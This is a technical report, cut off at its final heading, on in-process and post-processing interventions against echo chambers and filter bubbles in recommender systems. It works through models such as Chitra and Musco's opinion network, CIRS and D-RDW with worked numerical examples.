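# In-process and post-processing interventions against echo chambers in recommender systems

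## How recommenders work, what echo chambers are, and where one can intervene

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for one user from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. The items may be films, products, news articles, videos or other people's posts. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser argued in *The Filter Bubble* that such personalization shows each person a selection of the world that no one else sees. People have worried ever since that software built to give users more of what they like will also hide views they do not hold.

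A platform can try to counter echo chambers by changing how its recommender learns and scores items, which is an in-process intervention. It can also leave the scores alone and reorder, remove or replace items in the resulting list, which is a post-processing intervention. The choice matters partly because only the platform can retrain its model, while anyone with access to the finished list can rearrange it.

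### The path of one post

Suppose a recommender has to decide whether to show a user a post arguing for a congestion charge. It starts with a log of the user's behaviour from before the post was written. Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendation with Generative Models*, distinguish explicit feedback, such as star ratings, from implicit feedback, such as views and clicks. A social feed has mostly implicit feedback to work with. This user's log might contain two articles on cycling, a video about parking fines watched to the end, and several hundred posts scrolled past.

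The platform then trains a model on the logs of all its users. Real systems are elaborate, but one of the older designs, matrix factorization, is easy to write down. It assigns each user $i$ a short list of numbers $u_i$ and each item $j$ another list $v_j$ of the same length, and it predicts the user's reaction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, $u_i \cdot v_j$. Training means choosing the numbers that minimize

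$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{on record}} (x_{ij} - u_i \cdot v_j)^2 \; + \; \gamma \Big( \sum_i \|u_i\|^2 + \sum_j \|v_j\|^2 \Big)$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the reaction on record and $\gamma$ sets a penalty on large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting noise. Nothing in the formula refers to what a post is about. But users who reacted alike end up with similar numbers, and so do items that the same people liked, so a model with no political information in it can still sort people by their politics. A brand-new post has no reactions yet, and the system has to start from its text, its author or its topic (engineers call this the cold-start problem).

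Running the full model on every post for every visit would take too long, so a faster first pass retrieves a few hundred or a few thousand items for the user, called the candidate set. If this pass misses the congestion-charge post, later ranking cannot recover it. The model then scores each candidate. The base recommender is the system that produces these scores, before anyone corrects its output. The platform sorts the candidates by score and shows the user the top of the list. Suppose the post comes fourth. The user reads it or scrolls past, the platform logs the reaction, and the next round of training uses it.

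### The feedback loop

The recommender trains on reactions to its own recommendations. This feedback loop can narrow a feed in two ways. First, the log records reactions only to items the user saw, so someone who never saw a post against the congestion charge has no recorded interest in such posts, even if they would have liked one. Second, reading the recommended posts may change the user's interests or opinions.

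Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when changes in a user's interests grow without limit. They describe a user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$ as a number $\mu_t(a)$, which is large and positive for an item the user likes and negative for one the user dislikes. This number may change each time the user is shown the item. They call the interests degenerate if their distance from their starting values, $\|\mu_t - \mu_0\|$, eventually exceeds any bound.

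A user's interest in an item can drift to an extreme under weak assumptions. Suppose the system keeps showing the item forever, and that there is a level of interest above which another showing always has a chance of raising the interest and below which it always has a chance of lowering it. Then, under a mild continuity condition, the interest will eventually pass any given limit, though it may come back. If each change in interest also has a maximum size, and far out on either side the average change is outward by at least some fixed amount, the interest goes to one extreme and stays there. Even random recommendations cause this drift, though slowly. A recommender can speed the drift up or slow it down, but it can prevent it only by showing each item a limited number of times.

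Jiang and colleagues then simulated one user, a pool of 100 items and five recommenders, each showing five items at a time for 5,000 steps. A click moved the user's interest in that item by a small fixed amount, and a showing without a click moved it by the same amount the other way. All the recommenders except one that picked at random soon settled on the same few items. An artificial "optimal oracle" that always chose the items with the strongest drift narrowed fastest, followed by an oracle with perfect information about the user's current interests. Two standard algorithms, which estimate those interests from clicks and deliberately try unfamiliar items, narrowed more slowly.

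The accurate recommender narrowed faster than the less accurate ones, which suggests that better prediction will not cure the problem. Adding a little noise to the oracle's scores made the degeneration worse, because it turned up items with a stronger drift than those the oracle had started with. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process. Steadily adding new items worked better for the two standard algorithms. Both stopped degenerating when the pool grew in proportion to time, and the one that always tries unseen items first also stopped with slower growth. The two oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested.

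These results depend on how Jiang and colleagues programmed their simulated user, whose interests grow with exposure, so they cannot show that real people's interests behave that way. The simulated user also has no friends, and liking one item does not affect whether the user likes another. The useful finding for a designer is that accuracy, exploration and the supply of candidates change the speed.

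### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

Jiang and colleagues use "echo chamber" to mean the reinforcement of one user's interest by repeated exposure, and many computer scientists use the term similarly. This definition leaves out other people and distrust, which on another account is the defining feature of an echo chamber.

That account comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) separates two ways a person can end up listening to only one side. In an epistemic bubble, other voices are missing, possibly without anyone intending it. For example, people choose their friends for company, then get their news from them. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble in which personalization leaves out the other voices. In an echo chamber, members may hear other voices but have learned to regard them as dishonest or malicious, and they give fellow members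 unusually high trust. The beliefs that hold the group together include the reasons for distrusting everyone else. A community can be both an epistemic bubble and an echo chamber, to different degrees.

Bubbles and echo chambers call for different treatment. Someone in a bubble has no prior reason to dismiss an outsider, so hearing the missing argument may be enough. In an echo chamber, hearing it can do harm, which Nguyen explains using an idea from the philosopher Endre Begby. Suppose a leader tells followers that outsiders will call the group a cult. When outsiders do, the accusation has lost its force because the followers expected it, and the correct prediction gives them a reason to trust the leader more.

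This distinction matters for recommender design because a recommender directly controls what a feed omits but has little control over whom users trust. An engineer can quickly add posts from the other side to a feed, but whether readers take them as information or as enemy propaganda depends on factors outside the ranking formula. Nguyen's argument concerns how trust works and builds on a study of Rush Limbaugh's radio show and Fox News. Nguyen does not estimate how often exposure backfires or how many users of any platform are in an echo chamber in this strict sense.

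Researchers disagree about how common echo chambers and filter bubbles are. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature and found evidence that recommenders produce filter bubbles. But the Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (2022), found that echo chambers are much rarer than people assume and found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis.

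Part of the disagreement about echo chambers is about method. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann et al., 2024) compared how studies define and measure echo chambers, and found that both choices influence the result. Studies that map who connects with whom on a network tended to find echo chambers, while surveys tended not to. One plausible reason is that a map of reposts covers only one platform and its most active users, while survey respondents can also count television, newspapers and relatives. Hardly any of the studies measured distrust, so the dispute is mostly about bubbles, even where the papers call them echo chambers.

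Even "filter bubble" has several meanings. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) coded 40 empirical studies and found that some measure the bubble by what the system recommends, some by what users click on, and some by what users come to prefer. A person who has a varied feed but only opens posts from one side is in a bubble by the second measure but not by the first. Albert and colleagues class the simulation by Jiang and colleagues as a study of preferences, which are the hardest of the three to observe in real people.

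### What to measure

Three quantities come up again and again in tests of interventions.

Researchers usually measure ranking accuracy with normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). They hide some of a user's real clicks, have the recommender produce a list, and check how near the top the hidden items appear. A hit in position $k$ earns $1/\log_2(k+1)$ points, so first place is worth 1, second about 0.63 and third 0.5. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. If a list has three places and the two hidden items land in first and third, the score is 1.5 out of a possible 1.63, or 0.92. If they land in second and third, it drops to 0.69. The hidden clicks come from a log that an earlier recommender helped to shape, and an item the user would have liked but never saw counts as a miss. The test therefore tends to favour lists that resemble the old ones,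 a weakness that matters particularly when evaluating interventions against echo chambers.

Exposure diversity is how varied the viewpoints or sources in the list are. A simple measure is the share of political posts from the side the user does not support. Other measures are how evenly the list is divided among sources, or how far apart its items lie on a left–right scale. All of these require someone to label the items, and none of them measures how the list affects the reader.

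Affective polarization is the gap between warmth towards one's own political side and warmth towards the other. Researchers measure it with a "feeling thermometer", a survey question on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. Some experiments report only the rating of the other party, where an increase is an improvement. Neither version measures people's policy beliefs or directly tests for the kind of distrust Nguyen describes, though one would expect that distrust and affective polarization to be correlated.

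### Three places to intervene

The scheme for classifying interventions by their place in the pipeline comes from research on fairness in machine learning, where the typical concern is a model that treats people worse because of their race or gender. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the learning objective or the model, and post-processing changes the trained model's outputs.

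*A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies the scheme to echo chambers, arguing that it is unfair to users to recommend them only content that leaves out diverse opinions. The scheme can be used without accepting this argument, because a recommender has training data, a model and an output whether or not its faults count as unfairness, and the congestion-charge post passes through all three. The survey defines echo chambers much as Nguyen does, as networks whose members discredit outsiders, but the algorithmic remedies it discusses mostly act on what people see.

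In this report, a pre-processing intervention changes the data before training. An in-process intervention changes the training objective, the learned parameters or the scoring function, and so produces different scores. A post-processing intervention takes the base recommender's scores or list as given and changes what the user sees. Other surveys define these categories differently.

### A pre-processing example: antidote data

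The survey's example of pre-processing is a method that adds made-up users to the training data. Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, took the idea from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants fake ratings to promote or demote a product. They used fake ratings, which they called antidote data, to reduce a measure of polarization.

Adding fake users works because matrix factorization fits the numbers for all users and films together. When fake users rate a film, they shift its numbers $v_j$, which shifts the predictions for every real user. To find good fake ratings, Rastegarpanah and colleagues start with arbitrary ones and train the recommender on real and fake data together. They calculate how a small change in each fake rating would alter polarization among the real users, move every fake rating a step in the helpful direction, reset any that leave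 the permitted range to the nearest limit, and train again. They repeat this until the ratings settle, mostly at one end of the scale or the other. The simpler approach of giving the fake users each film's average rating had much less effect.

"Polarization" here means the variance of the predicted ratings for a film across users, averaged over all films, and not political division. The data were ratings from the MovieLens site for 1,000 users and 1,000 films, with 11% of the possible ratings filled in.

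Alatawi and colleagues report that "1% more new data samples" cut polarization by 50%. In the original study, by Rastegarpanah and colleagues, the 1% refers to added fake users, who reduced polarization from 0.55 to 0.29, or 47%. The study gives a budget of 2% for a full 50% reduction. Ten fake users who each rate all 1,000 films add 10,000 ratings to roughly 110,000 real ones, so 1% more users means about 9% more data.

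The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance between predicted and actual ratings, rose only from 0.80 to 0.83 on the known ratings, but the top recommended film changed for 84% of users. This can happen because the error is averaged over known ratings, while recommendations are based on predictions of unknown ones. The error therefore doesn't show whether users would have liked the new top films any less.

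Another reason for caution is that, for at least one film, some of the polarization the treatment removed was the model's own exaggeration. Before the treatment, the predicted ratings for *Patch Adams*, one of the most divisive films, ranged well beyond the ratings real users had given it. The fake users pulled the predictions back into that range.

Rastegarpanah and colleagues deliberately chose a model that exaggerates polarization, so that there would be some to reduce. They also trained a model with eight numbers per user and film instead of four, and a penalty $\gamma$ a hundred times as strong. Its polarization was 0.20 without any fake users, lower than the antidote achieved with ten. It also predicted held-out ratings slightly better than the polarized model had before treatment, with an error of 0.87 against 0.90. Alatawi and colleagues expect accuracy to fall whenever polarization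 does, reasoning that the "correct" recommendations caused the polarization in the first place. Here, an in-process intervention that changed the model's size and training objective improved both.

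## In-process interventions: changing how the recommender scores

Most in-process interventions explicitly build the aim of reducing polarization into the model, rather than only adjusting its size or its penalty on large parameter values. A model that narrows the feed is then rated worse, even if it predicts clicks well.

### The joint loss

For interventions that change the training objective, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, give the usual form:

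$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{mitigation}$$

A loss measures how badly a model is doing, and training looks for the parameters that make it smallest. $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ is the ordinary recommendation loss, such as the sum of squared errors in matrix factorization. $\mathcal{L}_{mitigation}$ is a second loss, computed from the same model, that is large when the model does what the designer wants to avoid. For a user who reads about congestion charges, this second loss might be the squared gap between the average score of posts for the charge and the average score of posts against it. The mitigation weight $\lambda$, which multiplies the second loss here, sets how much it counts toward the total loss $\mathcal{L}$. When $\lambda = 0$, $\mathcal{L}$ is just the ordinary loss.

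Suppose training could end at either of two models. Model A has a recommendation loss of 10 and a mitigation loss of 6, and model B has losses of 11 and 2. With $\lambda = 0$, A has the lower total loss, 10 compared with 11. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A's total is $10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 13$ and B's is $11 + 0.5 \times 2 = 12$, so training would end at B, even though it predicts slightly worse. The totals are equal at $\lambda = 0.25$. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the units of both losses, so designers usually have to train the model at several values and compare the results.

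Wang and colleagues also count changes to the scoring function:

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = f_{rec}(u,i) + \Omega(u,i)$$

Here $\hat{y}_{ui}$ is the final score of item $i$ for user $u$, $f_{rec}$ is the ordinary score, and $\Omega$ is an adjustment inside the model. One choice of $\Omega$ subtracts an amount proportional to how often the platform has shown the item. If each showing lowers the score by 0.05, an item shown ten times drops from 2.0 to 1.5 and ranks below an unshown item with a score of 1.8. Another choice subtracts an estimate of the item's general popularity, which leaves the part of the score that is specific to the user.

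### A network administrator who dislikes disagreement

Chitra and Musco (2019) give an unusually clear application of the joint loss in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*. They use a model of opinions on a social network to study what happens when a platform keeps adjusting who hears from whom, and then add a penalty to the platform's objective. They published the work in 2020 as *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization*. Alatawi and colleagues use it as their example of an in-process method, while Wang and colleagues list it under changes to the network.

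The users follow a standard model from sociology, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each user $i$ has an innate opinion $s_i$ between −1 and 1, which never changes, and an expressed opinion $z_i$, which does. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between users $i$ and $j$, which a platform can alter by showing each of them more or less of what the other posts. At every step, each user averages their own innate opinion with the opinions their contacts expressed at the step before:

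$$z_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + d_i}\Big(s_i + \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, z_j^{\text{old}}\Big)$$

The sum runs over the user's contacts, and $d_i$ is the total weight of the user's links.

If someone has an innate opinion of 1 and their two contacts, each with weight 1, express 0 and −0.4, their expressed opinion moves to $(1 + 0 - 0.4)/3 = 0.2$. If everyone keeps updating this way, the opinions settle at $z^* = (I + K - W)^{-1}s$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights, $K$ is a diagonal matrix of the totals $d_i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

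Chitra and Musco then add a "network administrator", who stands for the platform and its recommender. They assume that people engage more with content they agree with, so the administrator tries to reduce disagreement, defined as

$$D = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2$$

In each round, the users' opinions settle, and the administrator then picks the weights that minimize $D$ for those opinions. Two limits keep the changes realistic. The square root of the summed squared changes in the weights may be at most $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the summed squared original weights. Each user's total weight must also stay the same, because otherwise the administrator would eliminate disagreement by cutting every link.

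Polarization rises even though it is not part of the administrator's objective. Chitra and Musco define polarization as the spread of expressed opinions, $P = \sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average opinion. Contacts on both sides pull a user towards the middle, and when the links to the other side weaken, the user drifts back to their innate opinion.

The algebra makes this exact. Let $C = \sum_i (z_i - s_i)^2$ be the distance between what people express and what they innately think. Whenever opinions have settled,

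$$P + 2D + C = \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

and the right-hand side never changes. The users' averaging minimizes $D + C$ for the given links, and the administrator minimizes $D$ for the given opinions, so $D + C$ can only fall from one round to the next. Then $P + D$, which is the constant minus $D + C$, can only rise. If the administrator does manage to reduce disagreement, polarization has to rise by at least as much.

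### Four users

A network of four people can be solved by hand. Ann and Bob have innate opinions of +1, and Cem and Dee have innate opinions of −1. Ann is linked to Bob and Cem to Dee with weight $1-b$, and Ann is linked to Cem and Bob to Dee with weight $b$. Each person therefore has one like-minded link and one opposing link, and the weights of the two links add up to 1.

By symmetry, Ann and Bob settle at some opinion $z$ and the other two at $-z$. Ann's averaging rule gives $z = \big(1 + (1-b)z - bz\big)/2$, so $z = 1/(1+2b)$. At $b = 0.5$, the opinions are ±0.5.

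Only the two opposing links produce disagreement, which equals $8bz^2$. With $z$ fixed, disagreement is proportional to $b$, so an administrator with no limit on changes cuts $b$ to 0 at once. The users then hear only from people like themselves, and their opinions move to ±1.

Chitra and Musco's remedy is to have the administrator minimize

$$D + \gamma \|W\|^2$$

where $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights in the table. This is a joint loss, with disagreement as the platform's ordinary objective and $\gamma$ in the place of $\lambda$. Because each user's total weight is fixed, the squares add up to the least when the weight is spread evenly. Concentrating it on a few links therefore costs something. The penalty contains no opinions at all and would be the same if the users were arguing about football.

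For the four users, $\|W\|^2 = 4\big((1-b)^2 + b^2\big)$, and the administrator's best choice is $b = (1 - z^2/\gamma)/2$, or 0 if that is negative. With $\gamma = 1$ and opinions starting at ±0.5, the administrator sets $b$ to 0.375, and opinions move to ±0.57. In the next round, the administrator sets $b$ to about 0.34, and opinions move to ±0.60. The changes shrink each round, and the values settle at $b \approx 0.31$ and opinions of about ±0.62.

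| | Opposing weight $b$ | Opinions | Polarization | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | ±0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement only | 0 | ±1.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| With penalty, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.31 | ±0.62 | 1.53 | 0.94 |

Polarization rises less with the penalty but still ends up 53% higher than at the start. The administrator benefits little, since disagreement falls by only 6%.

The outcome also depends sharply on $\gamma$. Below about 0.84, the only resting point for these four users is complete separation, and the opposing links disappear as they would without a penalty. With $\gamma = 1$, a network that has already split stays split, because opinions of ±1 make $b = 0$ the administrator's best choice. Restoring lost links requires a larger $\gamma$.

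### Reddit and Twitter

Chitra and Musco ran the same procedure on two real networks. The Twitter network had 548 users who debated the 2013 Delhi assembly election. The Reddit network had 556 users of a politics forum, and two users were linked if they had both posted in at least two other forums. Software had estimated each user's opinion from the tone of their posts. Chitra and Musco treated these estimates as settled opinions and worked backwards through the equation for $z^*$ to get innate opinions, clipping any values outside the range −1 to 1. They call the resulting innate opinions a rough estimate.

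At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, polarization rose about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter. These multiples are large partly because polarization started very low. Polarization as defined here cannot exceed the number of users, so a 700-fold rise among Reddit's 556 users means that it started below about 0.8. The typical Reddit user therefore started within 0.04 of the average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1.

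Chitra and Musco call this state "fragile consensus" and explain it with a random network of two equal camps whose innate opinions are all +1 or all −1. If each person has on average $k$ links to the other camp, polarization per person is roughly $1/(1+2k)^2$, the same formula as for the four users with $k$ in place of $b$. Polarization is 1/441 with ten such links each and 1/9 with one, so losing nine of the ten raises it 49-fold. The number of links within each camp makes no difference. In this model, a modest amount of contact between the camps produces near-agreement, and removing most of that contact undoes the agreement.

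The formula may also explain why disagreement on Reddit rose for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.7, even though the administrator was trying to reduce it. Going from ten opposing links to one makes disagreement nearly five times as large, because the few remaining links connect people who are much further apart in opinion. The administrator chooses as if opinions were fixed, but they change afterwards.

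With the penalty at $\gamma = 0.2$, polarization rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5% on either network, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. This weight was enough because opinions started so close together that cutting links gained the administrator very little, but it would not have helped the four users. The penalty also only limits the rise in polarization and does not make either network less polarized than it was before the administrator arrived.

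How far this result applies to real platforms depends on the averaging rule. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, everyone moves towards whatever they hear, so contact with the other side always moderates people. Nobody in the model distrusts outsiders, so an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense cannot form. The model does describe filter bubbles, and in that setting it is a useful warning that a platform can polarize its users without aiming to.

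### Correcting for over-exposure

Real recommenders usually predict clicks or viewing time and have no direct access to opinions. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, looked for a signal in that kind of data and settled on boredom. An ordinary recommender assumes that someone who likes dance videos will like the thirtieth in a row as much as the first. Their system, whose name stands for "counterfactual interactive recommender system", separates a user's lasting interest in an item, $\hat{y}_{ui}$, from their satisfaction with it at a given moment:

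$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \frac{\hat{y}_{ui}}{1 + e_t(u,i)}, \qquad e_t(u,i) = \alpha_u \beta_i \sum_{l} \exp\!\left(-\frac{t - t_l}{\tau} \cdot \mathrm{dist}(i, i_l)\right)$$

The over-exposure $e_t$ sums a contribution from every item $i_l$ the user has seen in the session. The contribution is larger if the earlier item was similar (a small $\mathrm{dist}$) or recent (a small $t - t_l$), and $\tau$ sets how fast it fades. $\alpha_u$ measures how easily the user tires of repetition, and $\beta_i$ measures how quickly the item becomes tiresome. Training estimates both from the logs, together with the interest.

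For example, a user might have an interest of 0.9 in dance and 0.6 in cooking, with $\alpha_u\beta_i$ equal to 0.5. After the user watches two dance videos with identical tags, a third with the same tags has an over-exposure of 1 and a predicted satisfaction of 0.45. A cooking video that has little in common with them stays close to 0.6, so the recommender ranks it first. Because the formula multiplies time by distance, an earlier video with exactly the same tags has a distance of zero and counts in full, however long ago in the session the user saw it.

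The logs record how people reacted to a video after the sequence the old recommender had shown them. The correction is counterfactual because the fitted formula estimates how they would have reacted after a different sequence. Gao and colleagues use these estimates to train a second component by reinforcement learning. Before real users see the system, this component recommends videos to simulated users, receives their predicted satisfaction as a reward, and adjusts its choices to increase the total reward over a session.

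Evidence for the boredom effect comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app that employs several of the researchers. Gao and colleagues analysed 34 million views by 7,176 users in one week of August 2020. The more videos with a given tag people had watched in the past hour, the smaller the share of the next one they watched and the less time they spent in its comments. The researchers regard this as proof that over-exposure lowers satisfaction, but part of the pattern could arise because people who skip through videos tend to fit more of them into an hour. Someone who watches fifty videos with the same tag in an hour can spend little more than a minute on each, on average. The people in the sample were also heavy users, averaging nearly 700 views a day.

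To test the system, Gao and colleagues used Kuaishou data in which almost every user had watched every video, so they could look up a real reaction to nearly any recommendation. To model boredom, they made simulated users leave when the recommendations became too repetitive. In sessions of up to 100 videos, CIRS produced the highest total satisfaction of all the systems they tested. A standard algorithm that balances favourites against unfamiliar items had the highest satisfaction per video and the shortest sessions, because it soon kept recommending the same few favourites.

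A version of CIRS without the over-exposure formula also learned to keep users for all 100 videos, so much of CIRS's advantage over ordinary recommenders seems to come from the reinforcement learning, with the formula adding a further gain. The advantage disappeared when the simulated users became very easily bored and the rule covered the last four or more videos. When it covered five, CIRS did worse than the plain model it had learned from.

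CIRS avoids the repetition that the leaving rule penalizes, so some success in the test was to be expected. The bigger problem for echo chambers is that repetition is defined by the videos' category tags, such as food and sports, and not their viewpoint. A system that alternates between cooking and one-sided political videos would look varied by this measure, and a user who tires of attacks on the congestion charge may get gardening videos instead of arguments for the charge.

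### Rewarding variety directly

CIRS has no term for diversity in its reward, and variety appears only because repetition lowers satisfaction. A designer who wants variety even when users are happy without it can put it into the reward. Wang and colleagues give the general form

$$R_t = \eta \cdot Acc(a_t) + (1 - \eta) \cdot Div(a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the item or list the system shows at step $t$, $Acc$ measures how well it fits the user, and $Div$ measures how varied it is. Here the weight $\eta$ multiplies accuracy, so a lower $\eta$ means a stronger intervention.

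Suppose a list of posts that all oppose the congestion charge has an accuracy of 0.9 and a diversity of 0, while a mixed list has an accuracy of 0.8 and a diversity of 0.5. At $\eta = 0.7$, the mixed list scores higher, with 0.71 to the one-sided list's 0.63. At $\eta = 0.9$, the one-sided list scores higher, with 0.81 to 0.77.

This is similar to the joint loss with its sign reversed, but differs in practice in two ways. A reinforcement learner maximizes the sum of rewards over many steps, so it can recommend a weaker list now if that leads to better ones later. It also needs only the value of the reward, whereas ordinary training uses information about how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. Many diversity measures don't provide this information. For instance, as the parameters change, the number of topics in a list stays the same until an item drops out, then jumps.

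According to Wang and colleagues, a system trained on this reward learns to balance short-term accuracy against long-term diversity, which counteracts the narrowing, but they give no figures for the effect. A simulation in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) shows how strongly these two goals can conflict. The simulated users favour what they already like, and their interests shift a little with each round of reactions. More personalized recommendations fitted the users better but covered fewer categories, and the four remedies the researchers tried reduced accuracy somewhat.

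Part of this conflict follows from how Tang and colleagues define accuracy. A recommendation counts as accurate if its match with the user's interests exceeds 0.7, where the interests are a list of numbers, one per category, whose squares add up to 1. Since 0.7 squared is 0.49, no user can pass that threshold in more than two categories. Nearly every item belongs to only one category, so a list covering five categories must score low on accuracy, even for a user with broad tastes. It helps to check for this before combining $Acc$ and $Div$ in one reward, because their definitions may already determine much of the trade-off.

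### Moving the learned numbers

A trained recommender describes each user by a list of numbers, and an engineer can change these directly. Wang and colleagues describe a system called TD-VAE-CF that does so with one addition:

$$z_u' = z_u + \alpha \cdot v_{CAV}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

In this formula, $z_u$ is the list of numbers for user $u$ (not an opinion, as it was above), $v_{CAV}$ is a direction in the space of such lists, and $\alpha$ is the step length. CAV stands for "concept activation vector". Engineers find one by taking items with known labels, such as left-leaning and right-leaning articles, and looking for the direction that best separates the two groups.

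Suppose two numbers represent each user and post, the first for interest in transport and the second for hostility to the congestion charge. The user is at (0.9, 0.8), a post against the charge is at (1, 1), a post for it is at (1, −1), and a football post is at (0.2, 0). Multiplying entry by entry and adding up gives the posts scores of 1.7, 0.1 and 0.18, so the post for the charge comes last. Moving the user 0.7 along the direction (0, −1), to (0.9, 0.1), changes the scores to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.18, so the user still gets transport posts, but from both sides.

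This is more precise than a general push for variety, which might have promoted the football. Wang and colleagues report that the method increases diversity while preserving overall relevance, but again give no figures. The direction and size of the step are hard to choose. A step of 1.0 would have taken this user to (0.9, −0.2) and put the post for the charge on top, replacing one slant with another. A user who already favours the charge needs a step in the opposite direction. The learned numbers are also unlabelled, so if the left-leaning articles in the sample happen to be longer or more urban, the step will also shift users towards long, urban articles.

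Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Multi-player Bandits for Explainable Recommendation Diversification*, move the items instead of the users. They add a table of small changes $\Delta$ to the learned numbers of all the items, and look for the table that maximizes

$$\big\|\lambda_2 \cdot Accuracy + (1-\lambda_2) \cdot Diversity\big\|^2 - \lambda_1 \|\Delta\|_1$$

where $\lambda_2$ multiplies accuracy and $\lambda_1$ multiplies the total size of the changes. The second term keeps most of the changes at or near zero, and the ones that remain show the engineers which features have the most influence on diversity. That is the "explainable" part of the title, and here too "counterfactual" refers to a what-if question, namely how little one would have to change to get a more diverse list.

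Measures of diversity often change in jumps, so Zhang and colleagues search by trial and error. They assign each entry in the table a multi-armed bandit, a simple learning algorithm that picks one of a few allowed changes, usually the one that has earned the most reward so far and occasionally a random one. The system then recomputes everyone's recommendations and gives all the bandits the same reward. This works with any measure of diversity and any recommender that represents items by numbers. However, 10,000 items with 64 numbers each require 640,000 bandits, and the shared reward gives little information about the effect of any one bandit's choice. Changing an item's numbers also affects every user, so the method is better suited to a catalogue that is too uniform than to one user who sees only one side.

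### Building political targets into a news recommender

Very few of these methods have an explicitly political target. One that does is the news recommender in *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a graph connecting readers to the articles they clicked on. It takes three-step random walks from a reader to an article they opened, then to another reader of that article, then to another article that person opened. Articles where many walks end get a high score.

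The system then chooses the highest-scoring set of 20 articles that meets quotas set by the editors. In the test, 15% of the list had to mention government parties only, 15% opposition parties only, 15% both, 15% independent or foreign parties, and 40% no party. Other quotas covered positive and negative tone. If the articles within reach cannot fill the quotas, the method allows longer walks, so the quotas can affect which articles get a score. Li and colleagues call this stage in-processing because it produces the candidate list, although the system applies the quotas to articles that the walks have already scored.

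D-RDW was tested on 15,339 readers of the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* and compared with three neural networks. The Gini coefficient measured how unequally the party groups were represented in the lists, with 0 meaning equal shares. The quotas imply a value of 0.25, which D-RDW matched exactly, while the neural networks without correction scored between 0.87 and 0.88. Training D-RDW used 2.8 watt-seconds, against 327 to 523 for the networks.

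Accuracy appears to have been unaffected, but it was measured on the scores before the quotas apply, so the result does not show whether readers would click less on the balanced list. Li and colleagues measured the chance that a system scores a clicked article above an ignored one, where 0.5 is guessing. D-RDW reached 0.554 and the neural networks 0.549 to 0.564. None of the systems was much better than guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose.

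Re-ranking the neural networks' lists could also meet the quotas as exactly as D-RDW did. The methods differed more in how much the news stories varied from one reader's list to another's. On this measure, where a lower score means more stories in common, D-RDW scored 0.39 and the re-ranked networks about 0.6. An earlier random-walk method without the quotas scored 0.44, so most of D-RDW's advantage over the re-ranked networks probably comes from the walks.

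### Access, targets and retraining

All of these methods need access to the recommender's internals. The joint loss and the diversity reward require control over training, and shifting a representation requires reading the learned values and replacing them. Outside researchers lack this access to commercial platforms, so they work with simulated users, public data sets and small networks, or have co-authors at the company.

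These interventions also need a target that a computer can calculate for millions of items. Chitra and Musco's administrator needs an opinion for every user, CIRS needs category tags, and D-RDW needs party mentions. Each is a proxy for something harder to measure, and the proxy can fail. For example, an article that mentions the opposition only to ridicule it still counts toward D-RDW's opposition quota. None of the methods here has a target for distrust, which Nguyen considers essential to an echo chamber, and it is hard to see how one could be derived from click logs.

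Finally, the platform has to retrain the model, or at least deploy a changed one. With a joint loss, the engineers have to train the model again for every value of $\lambda$ they want to try. Shifting a representation avoids this at first, but the next retraining changes the learned representations, so the engineers have to find the direction again. Because of the feedback loop, a $\lambda$ that was right for the old logs may also be too weak or too strong for the new ones.

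## Post-processing interventions: changing what is shown

A post-processing intervention does not change the base recommender's scores, so the model needs no retraining. An engineer can try a different mitigation weight by rerunning only the step that picks and orders the items.

### Choosing a set

Most of these methods are versions of one problem, which is to pick the $K$ items from the candidate set $C$ that maximize relevance plus weighted diversity:

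$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \subseteq C,\; |S| = K} \Big( \sum_{i \in S} s(u,i) + \lambda \cdot Div(S) \Big)$$

Here $s(u,i)$ is the base recommender's score for item $i$ and user $u$, $Div(S)$ measures how varied the set $S$ is, and $\lambda$ is the weight on diversity. When $\lambda = 0$, the solution is the $K$ items with the highest scores.

Diversity is a property of the whole list, so a post against the congestion charge adds variety if the other posts favour the charge, but not if they also oppose it. An exact solution would therefore have to compare whole lists, and there are about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to pick 10 items from 500. In practice, systems usually choose greedily. They fill the first place, then repeatedly add the item that contributes most to the list so far, until the list is full. For this example, a greedy system calculates fewer than 5,000 scores.

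### Maximal marginal relevance

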